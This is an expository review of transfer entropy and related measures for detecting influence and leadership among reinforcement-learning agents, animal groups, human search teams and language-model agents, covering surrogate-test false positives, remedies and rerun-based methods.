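In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) checked the surrogate test on pairs of learning agents that had no influence on each other, because the two agents in each pair came from separate training runs and had never shared an environment.

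The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Such an agent usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes explores by acting at random. The exploration rate started at 100% and fell to a floor of 2% by round 7,823 of 12,000. In the first game, a public goods game, agents choose whether to cooperate and see only how many cooperated in the previous round. In the second, a congestion game, agents advance along a corridor and the payoff depends on how many arrive together. For each game, Papadopoulos and Psannis drew 20 pairs for each of 100 seeds and tested every pair with 200 shuffles. A sound test should flag about 5% of the 2,000 pairs.

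On the full records, it flagged 100.00% in the public goods game and 99.95% in the congestion game.

Transfer entropy can be positive between two agents that don't influence each other if both explore less as training goes on. Suppose A and B each play 1 on half their steps in the first half of a record and never in the second half, and are independent within each half. Over the whole record, a 1 from A means the step is in the first half, where B also plays 1 more often. The transfer entropy is 0.069 bits in each direction. Training time is a common cause of both agents' actions, and shuffling A's actions over the whole record removes the resulting dependence from the surrogates but not from the real data.

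Discarding small values would not have helped, because a cutoff high enough to remove all the false links (median 0.012 bits) would also have removed 21.7% of the real links in a group of agents that did play together. The amount of data does not explain the false links either. In the public goods game, the test flagged 99.5% of pairs in the first 4,000 rounds, 6.6% in the next 4,000 and 3.05% in the last 4,000.

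Giving each agent its own exploration schedule left the rate at 100%, so the error does not require the agents to change in step. Holding exploration constant from the start reduced the rate to 23.5%. The remaining errors probably come from learning, which also changes behaviour over time. Even without agents, sequences of biased coin tosses gave 100% when the bias drifted and 5.80% when it stayed fixed at the same average. Animals that tire or people who improve with practice could therefore produce the same false links.

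### Three remedies

To reduce false positives, Papadopoulos and Psannis excluded the first 8,000 rounds of training. The false positive rate fell to 3.05% in the public goods game but only to 11.8% in the congestion game.

Shifting A's whole series by a random number of steps, a common alternative to shuffling, barely helped, because it also stops matching A's early rounds with B's early rounds. Shuffling A's actions only within blocks did work, with the record cut into 32 blocks of 375 rounds. Behaviour changes little within a block, so the shuffled data keep the drift and lose only the step-by-step link between A and B. This method used the whole record and gave 5.25% and 5.50%. Also conditioning the transfer entropy on the block gave 5.05% and 8.55%.

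The two games also differed in the number of learners. Each public goods run had one learner and an opponent that always defected, while each congestion run had four learners. When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners in the public goods game, every remedy failed.

| Procedure | Public goods, one learner | Congestion, four learners | Public goods, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, ordinary shuffle | 100.00% | 99.95% | not reported |
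| Early training excluded | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Conditioning on blocks | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

One likely reason is that agents who learn together keep changing in response to each other. After the first 8,000 rounds of the public goods game, 95.7% of the action series were stationary by a standard test with one learner, but only 43.7% were with four. That can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling within blocks worked in the congestion game, where the figure was 56.8%. The method also fails when behaviour changes quickly. False positives rose to 31.75% in a test where the probabilities changed appreciably within a block.

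A test could have a low false positive rate simply because it rarely detects anything. To rule this out, Papadopoulos and Psannis added real links of known strength to the public goods records by replacing the target's action with the source's previous one on a small fraction of rounds. With replacement on 4% of rounds, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning on blocks detected 58.0%, and excluding early training detected 48.5%. The result for exclusion is less comparable because that method uses only a third of the record, in which the agents' actions vary less. The ordinary shuffle on the whole record flagged 100% of cases with or without a link, so its detection rate is not evidence of sensitivity.

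Shuffling within blocks isn't always the most sensitive choice. In another test, the influencing agent's behaviour drifted slowly whatever the others did. Excluding early training detected 57.5% of this agent's links to the others, while shuffling within blocks detected 43.2%, because the latter preserves slow drift in the null and so also includes any influence transmitted through that drift.

Researchers who can rerun a simulation can also train the same agents many times and compare A with B across runs at the same round, which avoids pooling different stages of training. This method flagged 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the public goods game and 2 of 30 in the congestion game. Each test needed 50 runs in the public goods game and 30 in the congestion game, and 30 tests are too few to show that it performs better than methods that need less computation.

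### Influence computed from a learned model

When A estimates its influence on B from a model of other agents, A's experience with the alternatives to its chosen action limits the accuracy of the estimate. A trained agent that has two actions and explores on 2% of steps takes its less favoured action about 1% of the time, which was about forty times in the last 4,000 rounds of the public goods game.

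If agent A takes an action on 1% of steps, a record of 4,000 steps will contain about forty examples of it. Forty may be enough to estimate the other agent's average response, but influence depends on the situation. A situation that arises on 1% of steps will also come up about forty times, and if the action is equally rare there, the chance that the record contains no example of A taking it in that situation is about two in three. A neural network will still return a probability for that case, but it extrapolates from other situations or other actions, and nothing in the data constrains the result.

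An estimate of influence can depend heavily on what a model predicts for actions missing from the data. In Unused command, A always plays 1 during training, and the model learns that B then plays 1 with probability 0.9. Whatever the model predicts for the case where A plays 0, it fits the data equally well. If it predicts 0.9 again, the channel capacity from A to B is 0. If it predicts 0.5, the capacity is 0.148 bits, and if it predicts 0.1, which is correct, the capacity is 0.531 bits.

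If A rarely plays 0, ordinary accuracy checks don't reveal that a model has missed A's influence on B. When A plays 0 on one step in a hundred, for example, a model that ignores A and always predicts that B will play 1 is right on 89.2% of steps, while the best possible model is right on 90%.

How much this matters depends on the measure. In this example the inferior model misses only 0.025 bits of realized influence, but 0.531 bits of potential influence. Because potential influence is a maximum, estimating it also tends to pick out the model's errors. Suppose A has 64 actions, none of which affects B, and has tried each of them five times while B decided whether to play 1 by tossing a fair coin. There is a 75% chance that B played 1 all five times after at least one action and none of the five times after at least one other. In that case, a model that reproduced these frequencies would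 estimate A's potential influence at one bit, when it is actually zero. A model that smooths over similar actions would do better, but only if similar actions have similar effects.

The direct remedy is to have A try the neglected actions at random in the situations that matter. A hundred trials of one action in one situation would be enough to estimate the probability of B's response to within about ten percentage points. Where experiments are too expensive or dangerous, an analyst can train several models from different starting points and compare their predictions. Wide disagreement suggests that the models are extrapolating beyond the data, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since similar networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way. For actions with too little data, reporting A's influence as unknown is more accurate than reporting the model's figure.

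### What a report of influence should state

Papadopoulos and Psannis propose that any such measurement should report at least the estimator with its settings and software, the uncertainty of the result, the surrogate test, any processing of the data, and how the analyst handled early training or other known drift. Their experiments tested only the last of these. The report should also state whether the figure is a measurement or a bound meant for training. A low value from a method such as MINE does not establish that the true value is low.

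The difficulties with the measures themselves call for several more details:

- the quantity, including whether it is realized or potential influence and whether anyone set A's actions from outside
- the order of moves within a step, the lag, and the length of history for each agent
- which other agents and signals the analyst recorded and conditioned on, and which plausible common causes are missing
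- the entropy of each agent's actions, since a low score may only mean that one of them hardly varied
- how often A took each action in the situations that matter, especially if a learned model supplied the alternatives
- how many pairs the analyst tested, and how many separate runs the result covers

The number of runs matters because identical learning programs can end up behaving very differently. Over 100 runs of one Q-learning set-up, the mutual information between what an agent saw and what it did ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits.

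A report that finds no influence should also give the weakest link the test could have detected. In the public goods game, links in which the source's action replaced the target's on 2% of rounds had a transfer entropy of about 0.0004 bits. With 12,000 rounds of data, all three remedies missed more than half of these links.

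## Finding leaders and followers in animal and human groups

Biologists use transfer entropy to work out which members of a moving group lead and which follow. They can rarely control what an animal does, so they usually rely on recordings of its movements.

### From tracks to a leader

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Record each animal's position over time, from video or GPS.
2. Turn the positions into a series that reflects the animal's decisions, such as its heading, speed or rate of turning.
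3. For every pair, estimate the transfer entropy in both directions, at a lag close to the animals' reaction time.
4. Subtract one direction from the other. The difference, $T(A\to B)-T(B\to A)$, is the net transfer entropy from A to B.
5. Average each animal's net transfer entropy over all its partners, and call the animals above some threshold leaders.

Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, write the average for animal $i$ in a group of $N$ as

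$$\chi^{(i)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(T(i\to j)-T(j\to i)\big)$$

The net transfer entropy from A to B correctly indicates that A leads in the command case, where it is 0.531 bits, and that B leads in the persistent B case, where A copies B and it is −0.469 bits. But it is also 0.531 bits in the shared signal case, where B ignores A. A net value of zero is ambiguous too. If two agents copy each other's last action, with a mistake one time in ten, the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits in each direction, so the net value is zero, as it is for two agents that act independently. A study should therefore report the transfer entropy in both directions as well as the difference.

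### Fish, bats and termites

In *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*, Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016) tested the approach on simulated zebrafish in which they could set the leader. According to Basak and colleagues, net transfer entropy identified leaders and followers in this model more accurately than cross-correlation or a method that matches extreme events.

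*Virtual social interaction reveals that the dorsal habenula-IPN pathway is essential* compared trials with and without shocks in live zebrafish. The transfer entropy and net transfer entropy between the speeds of two fish were both higher in the shock trials (p = 0.02 and p = 0.015, respectively). Both measures could have risen even if the fish did not influence each other more, because fish that change speed more often have more information to share, and a shock that both fish feel is a common cause of changes in their speeds.

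According to Basak and colleagues, Orange and Abaid (2015) found a leader–follower relationship between the front bat and the rear bat in flight. In a termite tandem run, the follower keeps touching the tip of the leader's abdomen. *Mathematics of Herding* (2026) cites studies of blind termites in which information, measured as transfer entropy, passed almost exclusively from leader to follower. Observers can already see which termite leads, so this result is more useful for checking the method than for learning about termites.

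### Informative and misinformative fish

An average over a whole recording can hide the moments when one animal's movement is most informative about another's. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, therefore calculated transfer entropy separately for each moment. They filmed groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, in ten one-hour trials, and recorded 455 U-turns by the whole group. The source variable was the difference between two fish's headings, and the target variable was the second fish's change of heading 0.12 seconds later, the lag at which average transfer entropy was highest.

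The local transfer entropy at step $n$ is

$$t_{X\to Y}(n)=\log_2\frac{p(y_n\mid y_{\text{past}},x_{\text{past}})}{p(y_n\mid y_{\text{past}})}$$

Local transfer entropy is positive if knowing the source's past raises the predicted probability of what the target actually did, and negative if it lowers that probability. Its average is the transfer entropy. Jaques and colleagues used a similar log ratio as their influence reward in the game Harvest.

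In the school, local values were low while the fish circled steadily and largest in the middle of a U-turn. A fish that had already turned was informative about those that turned after it, while one that had not yet turned was misinformative about those turning before it, because its steady course made their turns look less likely. The first fish to turn was therefore informative about all the others, and the last was misinformative about all of them. Positive values were strongest when the target fish was behind the source, and negative values were strongest when the target was beside the source and facing the opposite way.

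Crosato and colleagues describe these values as an outside observer's gains and losses in predictability, not as effects of one fish on another, so calling a fish misinformative doesn't mean that it misled the others. The order of turning could produce much of this pattern by itself, because the early fish would help to predict the late ones even if all five were reacting to the same disturbance with different delays. A shared disturbance is less likely because the tank was surrounded by curtains, evenly lit and isolated from vibration. Crosato and colleagues pooled the data from all the fish on the assumption that they behave alike, so the results concern the order within each turn and can't show whether some fish were habitual leaders.

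### People on a search

In *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues (2026) analyzed GPS tracks from 18 searchers in six search-and-rescue teams in Virginia. They first chose a leader for each team by comparing who tended to cover ground before the others. They then measured transfer entropy from the leader's speed to each follower's and compared it with 1,000 surrogates made by shuffling the leader's record in 60-second blocks.

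Transfer entropy was positive in four teams and negligible in two. Teammates' speeds had a median correlation of 0.78, with a typical delay of about two seconds. The chosen leaders were often near the middle of their group. In the team whose members' speeds matched least, the leader was near the middle only 14% of the time and sent followers very little information.

These results are weak evidence of leadership, because Hashimoto and colleagues measured transfer entropy only from leader to follower. A positive value could also come from two searchers who respond to each other equally. Terrain is also a plausible common cause. In the study's fitted curves, a 20% gradient roughly halves a searcher's speed, and teammates were typically only 17 metres apart. A follower who reaches a slope a few seconds after the leader will therefore slow down a few seconds later, even without responding to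 the leader. Conditioning on the slope under each searcher would help separate the effect of terrain from the leader's influence.

### Simulations in which the leader is known

Researchers test these methods on simulated groups because nobody knows for certain who leads a real school of fish. Many use a version of the Vicsek model, in which particles move at constant speed and each repeatedly adopts the average heading of its neighbours, plus random noise. Researchers make a particle a leader by giving its heading more weight in its neighbours' averages.

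Basak and colleagues gave one leader a weight of 1.05 and every follower 1.00, then tried to identify the leader from its average net transfer entropy, $\chi$. Their score is the probability that a leader has a higher $\chi$ than a randomly chosen follower, so guessing gives 0.5. Their best scores were 0.999 with two particles, 0.915 with ten and 0.867 with fifteen. At 0.867, roughly two of the fourteen followers would have a higher $\chi$ than the leader on average. Larger groups are harder because the particles in each pair also respond to others.

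The method did badly with almost no noise, because the particles soon moved in parallel and gave no further evidence of who was following whom. It also did badly with heavy noise, which hid their interactions. Leaders and followers were harder to tell apart in short records of 12,000 steps, though a search team recorded once a second would need more than three hours to produce that many.

Leaving out the times when two animals are too far apart to interact is one way to get more from a limited record. Basak and colleagues estimate transfer entropy only from steps when the pair is within a cutoff distance $\lambda$. In their example, a follower copies a leader's coin tosses when the two are within distance $R$ and otherwise acts at random, and all distances up to the maximum are equally likely. Transfer entropy is 1 bit for any cutoff up to $R$, but only 0.19 bits at a cutoff of $2R$, because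 half the steps then contain no interaction.

The true interaction distance is usually unknown, but transfer entropy starts to fall once the cutoff distance exceeds it. The simplest way to estimate the interaction distance is to pick the cutoff at which transfer entropy falls most steeply. When records are short and noisy, this rule can pick out a chance dip instead, so Basak and colleagues also tried looking for a broad valley in a graph of the slope. At moderate noise, the second rule worked well with 12,000 steps or more, but with 6,000 steps it failed for interaction distances of 3 units or more in a box about 10 units wide.

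Sun, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders*, looked for covert leaders, which the rest of the swarm treats like any other member. In their simulation, these leaders made up 15% of the swarm and had the goal of moving right, but otherwise interacted with neighbours in the usual way. The clearest difference was that, as the swarm organized itself, leaders received markedly less conditional transfer entropy than followers, although nobody could pick out the leaders by eye. A leader's movements depend partly on its own goal, so its neighbours' movements are less useful for predicting them.

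Sun and colleagues estimated the behaviour of leaders and followers separately, which required knowing in advance which agents were leaders. Their method therefore cannot yet be used to find covert leaders in a real swarm.

Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, compared transfer entropy with influence calculated directly from the model's equations. They defined one particle's influence on another as how far it turns the other's heading at each step, which depends on its weight and the angle between their headings. With noise held constant, transfer entropy rose almost linearly with influence. When they held a positive weight constant and raised the noise, transfer entropy rose and then fell, but influence kept growing because the particles' headings differed more and so they turned each other further.

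To find out why, Pang and Wang switched off the noise in one particle at a time. Noise in the influencer raised transfer entropy, because it gave the influencer more information to pass on. Noise in the follower lowered it overall, because the follower's movements then depended less on the influencer. So if two animals respond equally strongly to each other, the more erratic one will tend to look like the leader. Comparisons between species, or between calm and frightened animals, have the same problem.

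### Information from a follower that has no influence

Net transfer entropy also hides errors in the individual directions. In *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion*, Sattari and colleagues simulated a leader and a follower that never affected the leader, but they still found positive transfer entropy from follower to leader.

They divided the flow into three parts. The first is intrinsic mutual information, a quantity from cryptography. Suppose the source's current state and the target's next state belong to two people who want to share a secret, while an eavesdropper knows the target's current state. The amount they can keep secret is the information that comes only from the source. It is not computable in practice, so Sattari and colleagues use an upper bound,

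$$I_{\text{intrinsic}}(X\to Y)=\min_{p(\bar y\mid y)} I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid \bar Y_t)$$

where $\bar Y_t$ is a blurred version of the target's current state. The minimum runs over every way of blurring it. With no blurring, the expression is transfer entropy. With complete blurring, it is delayed mutual information. Intrinsic information can therefore never exceed either of them. The other two parts follow by subtraction:

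- shared flow = delayed mutual information − intrinsic flow
- synergistic flow = transfer entropy − intrinsic flow

Sattari and colleagues then varied whether each particle used its own previous heading or a random one when taking the average. In some versions, the leader used its own previous heading only on every second step.

| Which particle remembers its heading | Flow from leader to follower | Flow from follower to leader (true influence: none) |
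|---|---|---|
| Neither | intrinsic | none |
| Follower | intrinsic, some synergistic | none |
| Leader | intrinsic and shared | shared, a little intrinsic |
| Both | all three | shared, a little intrinsic |
| Leader, every second step only | – | synergistic only |

The last row shows how synergy can appear without influence. The follower's heading shows where the leader was heading one step ago. If the leader's current heading is the same, the leader has just kept its course and is about to pick a new one at random; otherwise, it has just picked a new course and is about to keep it. Neither heading alone shows which will happen next. With only two possible headings, the transfer entropy from follower to leader would be 0.12 bits, all of it synergistic.

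Some of the false flow is intrinsic, which is more surprising because the measure is meant to isolate what comes from the source alone. Sattari and colleagues attribute this to the leader's history, a hidden variable that affects both particles. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where B usually repeats its action from two steps ago and A copies B's last action. A's action records what B did one step earlier. A forecaster needs that information to predict B's next action and can't get it from B's current action. Blurring B's current action therefore makes no difference, so all 0.531 bits from A to B are intrinsic.

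In the flocking model, the leader's next heading is its current heading plus noise, so its earlier headings wouldn't help predict the next one if the observer knew the current one exactly. They do help when the observer sorts headings into bins, such as the six 60-degree bins Basak and colleagues used. If the follower's heading is in a neighboring bin, the leader was probably there a moment ago, so it is probably still near the boundary and more likely to cross back. The follower's heading therefore helps predict the leader's next one, which can be mistaken for influence. Longer histories or finer bins would reduce this error, but both need more data.

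Applying the decomposition to one pair at a time could still give an observer some idea of whether followers in a larger group interact. In simulations with up to 15 followers, synergistic flow from the leader to one follower shrank as the group grew if the followers also responded to each other, but hardly changed if they responded only to the leader.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust intrinsic information. Pang and Wang found that it attributed most of the transfer entropy in their model to the influencer alone, whereas Williams and Beer's original measure generally classified most of it as synergy. Pang and Wang prefer the first result because a neighbour's heading enters the model only through the influence term, though they add that intrinsic information tends to understate synergy. De Lellis (2023), in *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics*, criticizes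 its use for working out who influences whom. Intrinsic information, like unique information in general, also does not account for outside common causes.

### What counts as leading

In *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*, Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) argue that leadership should be defined before it is measured. They define it broadly as an unequal potential to affect the paths of others, and distinguish several sources. Structural leadership comes from social structure, as when a calf follows its mother. Informed leadership comes from knowledge, such as where to find food. Emergent leadership comes only from the way animals interact. If each animal responds mostly to those ahead of it, the ones in front have more influence even without rank or special knowledge.

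Who counts as a leader also depends on the timescale and on who might be following. In a caribou herd, experienced animals may guide the whole migration while hungry mothers guide detours towards better grazing. A dominant male that herds females and chases off rivals affects where others go, but he may not be leading the migration.

Transfer entropy doesn't measure which animal is in front, though that is the easiest kind of leadership to see. An animal can also lead from behind, as a sheepdog does when it directs a flock. *Identifying differences in the rules of interaction between individuals* (2016) found that in pairs of the small freshwater fish *Gambusia holbrooki*, the fish usually in front changed speed more and was less likely to turn towards its partner. A fish may end up in front partly because it pays less attention to the other. *Selective social interactions and speed-induced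 leadership in schooling fish* (2024) gives evidence that fish align selectively with faster individuals, which would connect speed to influence.

That study also created artificial leaders and followers by pairing each fish's path with a delayed copy of itself. These pairs are useful for checking a method, but if a fish's turns were hard to predict from its own past, its pair would have high transfer entropy without one fish influencing another.

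A record of movements doesn't directly show which animals are **better informed**. An animal that knows where the food is will score highly on a measure of influence only if its knowledge changes how it moves and others then move in a related way. Sun and colleagues' work on covert leaders suggests that a weak response to neighbours may be another sign, but a stubborn or ill animal might respond just as weakly. Garland and colleagues think it may be impossible to infer informed leadership accurately without further knowledge of the system.

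**Being followed** is the sense of leadership closest to what transfer entropy detects. *Analysis of Pairwise Interactions in a Maximum Likelihood Sense to Identify Leaders* takes a similar definition, common in biology, from Krause and colleagues, in which some animals start moving in a new direction and others readily follow. But transfer entropy can also detect influence that isn't leadership. Garland and colleagues imagine a line of animals in which each follows only the one ahead but all of them avoid collisions. They expect transfer entropy to show every animal leading every other, because small sidesteps also carry information.

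Measures based on tracking data would miss some leaders. An animal may have the standing to lead but not affect the group during the recording, in which case it has potential influence but no realized influence. Others lead by signals that a tracker doesn't record, such as a call or a movement before take-off. If the lowest-ranking animals respond to the signal first, they may appear to be leading.

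Animals can also seem to follow when they are acting independently. *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, a 2024 study of golden shiners, compares this to a race, in which most runners are behind someone but all are just heading for the finish. To find out whether animals are following a supposed leader, a researcher has to change what that leader does. Robots make this possible, and Porfiri (2018) reviews experiments that use them to validate transfer entropy in zebrafish. If a robotic fish is programmed to move at random, whatever the real fish do, neither their behaviour nor a disturbance in the tank can explain its turns. Reliable transfer entropy from the robot to the fish is then evidence that they are responding to it.

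## Measuring influence between agents that use language

An analyst can sort a fish's headings into six bins and count how often one follows another, but this doesn't work for sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{80}$ possible messages of twenty words, so almost every long message in a record occurs only once, and counting would make any reply look perfectly predictable. Counting also treats messages with the same meaning as unrelated symbols if their wording differs, although "The meeting's off" and "they've cancelled the meeting" should affect B in much the same way.

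### Probabilities from a language model

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, even if nobody has written it before. The model was also trained on enough text to predict similar replies to messages that mean the same thing.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* uses these probabilities to define semantic transfer entropy:

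$$T(A\to B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(b\mid b_{\text{past}},a_{\text{past}},z_{\text{past}})}{p(b\mid b_{\text{past}},z_{\text{past}})}\right]$$

Here $b$ is B's reply, and $z_{\text{past}}$ is what everyone else has said. Suppose the model gives B's reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 from B's own earlier messages, and 1 in 125 when it can also use A's invitation. The reply has become eight times as likely, a gain of 3 bits. If the reply is six tokens long, that is 0.5 bits per token, the unit used in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025). The paper points out that because a model can read only a limited stretch of text, one can compute transfer entropy with a truncated history, but not directed information over the full history.

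The score still depends partly on wording. If A's message leads B to write "purchase" instead of "buy", the score rises although the meaning is the same. The paper accepts this limitation and calls the measure "semantic" because the probabilities come from a model of meaningful language, though the formula itself contains no theory of meaning.

To get the prediction without A, the method leaves A's messages in the text but masks the model's attention to them when it predicts B's reply. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens. Deleting the messages would change how the model processes everything after them. But with masking, some information from A can still affect the prediction, because the model processed the later messages with A's messages visible, and its representations of those later messages may contain some of that information.

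Masking a message can have a different effect from the peer saying nothing. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) took messages from peers who disagreed with a model and either masked them or replaced them with neutral filler. Relative to filler, masking removed 80% of the messages' effect in one model, which has layers that carry context by a route no attention mask can block. In two other models it removed 132% and 117%, so these models favoured the peers' answer less when the messages were masked than when filler replaced them.

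### Persuasion and therapy

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* reports its largest effect in 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Semantic transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 bits in the other direction, and 98% of conversations showed the same imbalance. Two other language models gave similar results.

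However, the score did not predict whether the persuadee donated (p = 0.84). It was also lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story or cited credentials. A high score means that the persuader's words help to predict the reply, so a series of direct questions could produce a high score without changing anyone's mind.

The method may also account for some of the imbalance. Language models often rely heavily on the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, and predict badly without them. If the persuader speaks first, masking the persuader hides those tokens, while masking the persuadee leaves them visible. This would also help explain why the persuader's score fell between the opening and the middle of the conversations, since the mask reached back only 16 turns and so stopped covering the opening as the conversation went on. A set of 3,000 artificial dialogues used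 "flexible" and "rigid" speakers. When the two kinds were paired with each other, they took turns to open, and the scores in the two directions were 0.51 and 0.45 bits. Starting every conversation with the same neutral text, and never masking it, would test this explanation.

In a third data set, of 133 counselling sessions, the flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 sessions that experts rated as low quality and 0.76 in the 110 they rated as high quality. The sessions used motivational interviewing, in which the therapist is supposed to draw out the client's own reasons for change, so the result fits the idea that poor therapists steer the conversation. But as the paper says, a causal reading needs the same assumptions as Granger causality, including that no unrecorded factor drives what both people say.

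### Premises and claims

The same paper applies partial information decomposition to 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. It defines redundancy as the smaller of the two premises' separate contributions, and it deletes premises instead of masking them. As a control, it pairs each claim with premises from other essays. The figures are in bits per token.

| Information about the claim | Its own premises | Premises from other essays |
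|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Unique to the first premise | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Unique to the second premise | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Synergistic | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The paper presents the positive synergy as a sign that premises predict more together than separately, but unrelated premises produced more synergy than real ones. The paper attributes this to its definition of redundancy: unrelated premises have almost no redundant information, so whatever the pair predicts is counted as synergy. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a synergy of 0.32 bits is not by itself evidence that two premises combine in meaning. A different definition of redundancy gave a synergy of 0.15 bits.

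The result for redundancy is more robust, since real premises overlapped about five times as much as unrelated ones. Adding premises also brought diminishing returns, as the information per premise fell from 0.73 bits per token with two premises to 0.48 with four.

When the paper masked the premises instead of deleting them, average synergy became slightly negative, and the estimates of how much information the premises provide about the claim rose by more than 5 bits per token. The paper attributes this to the length of the masked sequences and argues that dialogue avoids the problem because both predictions use the same sequence. Still, the distortion is about three times as large as the whole effect measured from persuader to persuadee.

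### Predicting the action instead of the words

Many software agents read a message and then take an action, such as approving a payment or running a program. If the analyst predicts that action instead of the reply, there are few possible outcomes, and differences in how the reply is worded no longer matter.

Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, trains two neural networks to predict the receiver's next action. One sees only the receiver's context $c$, including its earlier actions. The other also sees the recent messages $m$. The action-directed gain is the average improvement on data kept out of training:

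$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_1(u\mid c,m)-\log_2 p_0(u\mid c)\right]$$

where $u$ is the action the receiver took. As a check, Dubnov also shuffles the messages between test cases and measures how much worse the second network predicts.

The experiment used a simulated four-limbed walker and involved no language. Each limb received messages reporting the force that the other limbs were producing. With everything working, these messages improved prediction by 0.34 bits per action. When a limb failed and a weak central controller also dropped out, the gain was 2.28 bits, but this figure is very uncertain because the standard deviation between training runs of the predictors was 2.32. In the same conditions, a walker whose limbs received only their own readings strayed 2.40 units from its path, compared with 1.61 for the walker whose limbs exchanged messages.

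The messages did not reliably improve prediction of the walker's later error. By then, the movement of the body and the other limbs had obscured the effect of any one message. Dubnov therefore recommends measuring information at the point where a message enters into a decision, and testing separately whether the message improves the outcome.

Dubnov calls the result a predictive gain, not exact directed information. Directed information is defined by the true probabilities given the whole history, while these estimates depend on a few recent steps, limited data and what the two networks learned. As with DINE, uneven training of the two networks can make the estimate too high or too low. Like transfer entropy, the gain would be the same in the command and shared signal cases if nobody recorded the signal, and shuffling the messages would not distinguish them.

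### Change and coordination without a sender

Some scores don't try to identify a source. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose an "evolutionary distance" based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If $v_{i,t}$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s state in round $t$, the score is

$$D_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{v_{i,t}\cdot v_{i,t-1}}{\|v_{i,t}\|\,\|v_{i,t-1}\|}\right)$$

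Each term is zero if the agent's embedding points in the same direction as in the previous round, and it grows as the two directions diverge. Fan and colleagues use the score to spot groups that are repeating themselves or losing track of the discussion. It takes little compute, but its formula doesn't include a sender or compare what an agent wrote with what it would otherwise have written. The score therefore rises when an agent rewrites its own draft without reading anyone else's. If a colleague's message keeps an agent from changing its mind, that influence adds nothing to the score.

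*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for coordination among agents that exchange no messages. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better by settling into different roles.

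Riedl measures how well the agents' current guesses jointly predict the group's next error, and compares the result with shuffled data. Some shuffles mix up which agent made which guess, and others shift the agents' records in time relative to each other. Across 600 groups, three agents' guesses together predicted the next error only in groups whose prompt told agents to think about what others might do. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so this is good evidence that the instruction changed how the groups coordinated. The instruction did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded.

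The test does not show which agent influenced which. One agent's guess can affect another agent only by changing the feedback, which is a common cause because all ten agents receive it. Riedl therefore claims no causal direction beyond the order of events.

### Removing a message and rerunning the receiver

Influence is easier to measure between software agents than between fish or people, because an analyst can save an agent's entire input, change one message, and run the agent again as often as needed. Since the analyst intervenes on the message directly, there is no need to guess about hidden common causes.

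Suppose A checks refund requests and sends B a recommendation, and B decides. For one request, the analyst runs B 100 times with each of three messages. The counts are invented.

| What B receives | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A's real message, which recommends approval | 80 | 20 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 30 | 70 |
| A's message edited to recommend rejection | 10 | 90 |

Compared with neutral text, A's message raises the approval rate by 50 percentage points, plus or minus about 12 points due to chance. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.77 bits. If A recommended approval and rejection equally often for requests like this one, the information flow from A to B would be 0.40 bits. If A recommended approval 95% of the time, the flow would be only 0.08 bits.

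The 0.40 bits are also about the most that A could achieve with these two recommendations. A's potential influence may be greater, because some other message might affect B more, and nobody can test every possible message.

If B had approved 80 times regardless of which text it received, A would have had no effect. The request would have been the common cause, like the signal in the shared signal case.

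An analyst with access to the receiver's network can read the probabilities directly instead of counting. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a receiver's log probabilities for each candidate answer when it read a message with its log probabilities when they removed the message or scrambled its tokens. In the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages corrected an answer and 1.20% introduced an error.

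### What reruns have found

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models in which one drafts an answer and the other, which has its own evidence, gives the final answer. They ran the second model with and without the draft. Of the 2,667 cases that the second model could solve alone, it got 297 wrong after seeing the draft. This rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task.

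A model's answer can change between runs even without a message, so Gong and colleagues also compared two branches with equal numbers of runs, one with the message and one without. On one task, 17 correct answers became wrong with the message and 2 without it. As further evidence of influence, the second model gave the same wrong answer as the draft in 77 of the 82 cases they audited. When they edited correct drafts to reach a wrong conclusion without changing the second model's evidence, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations tested.

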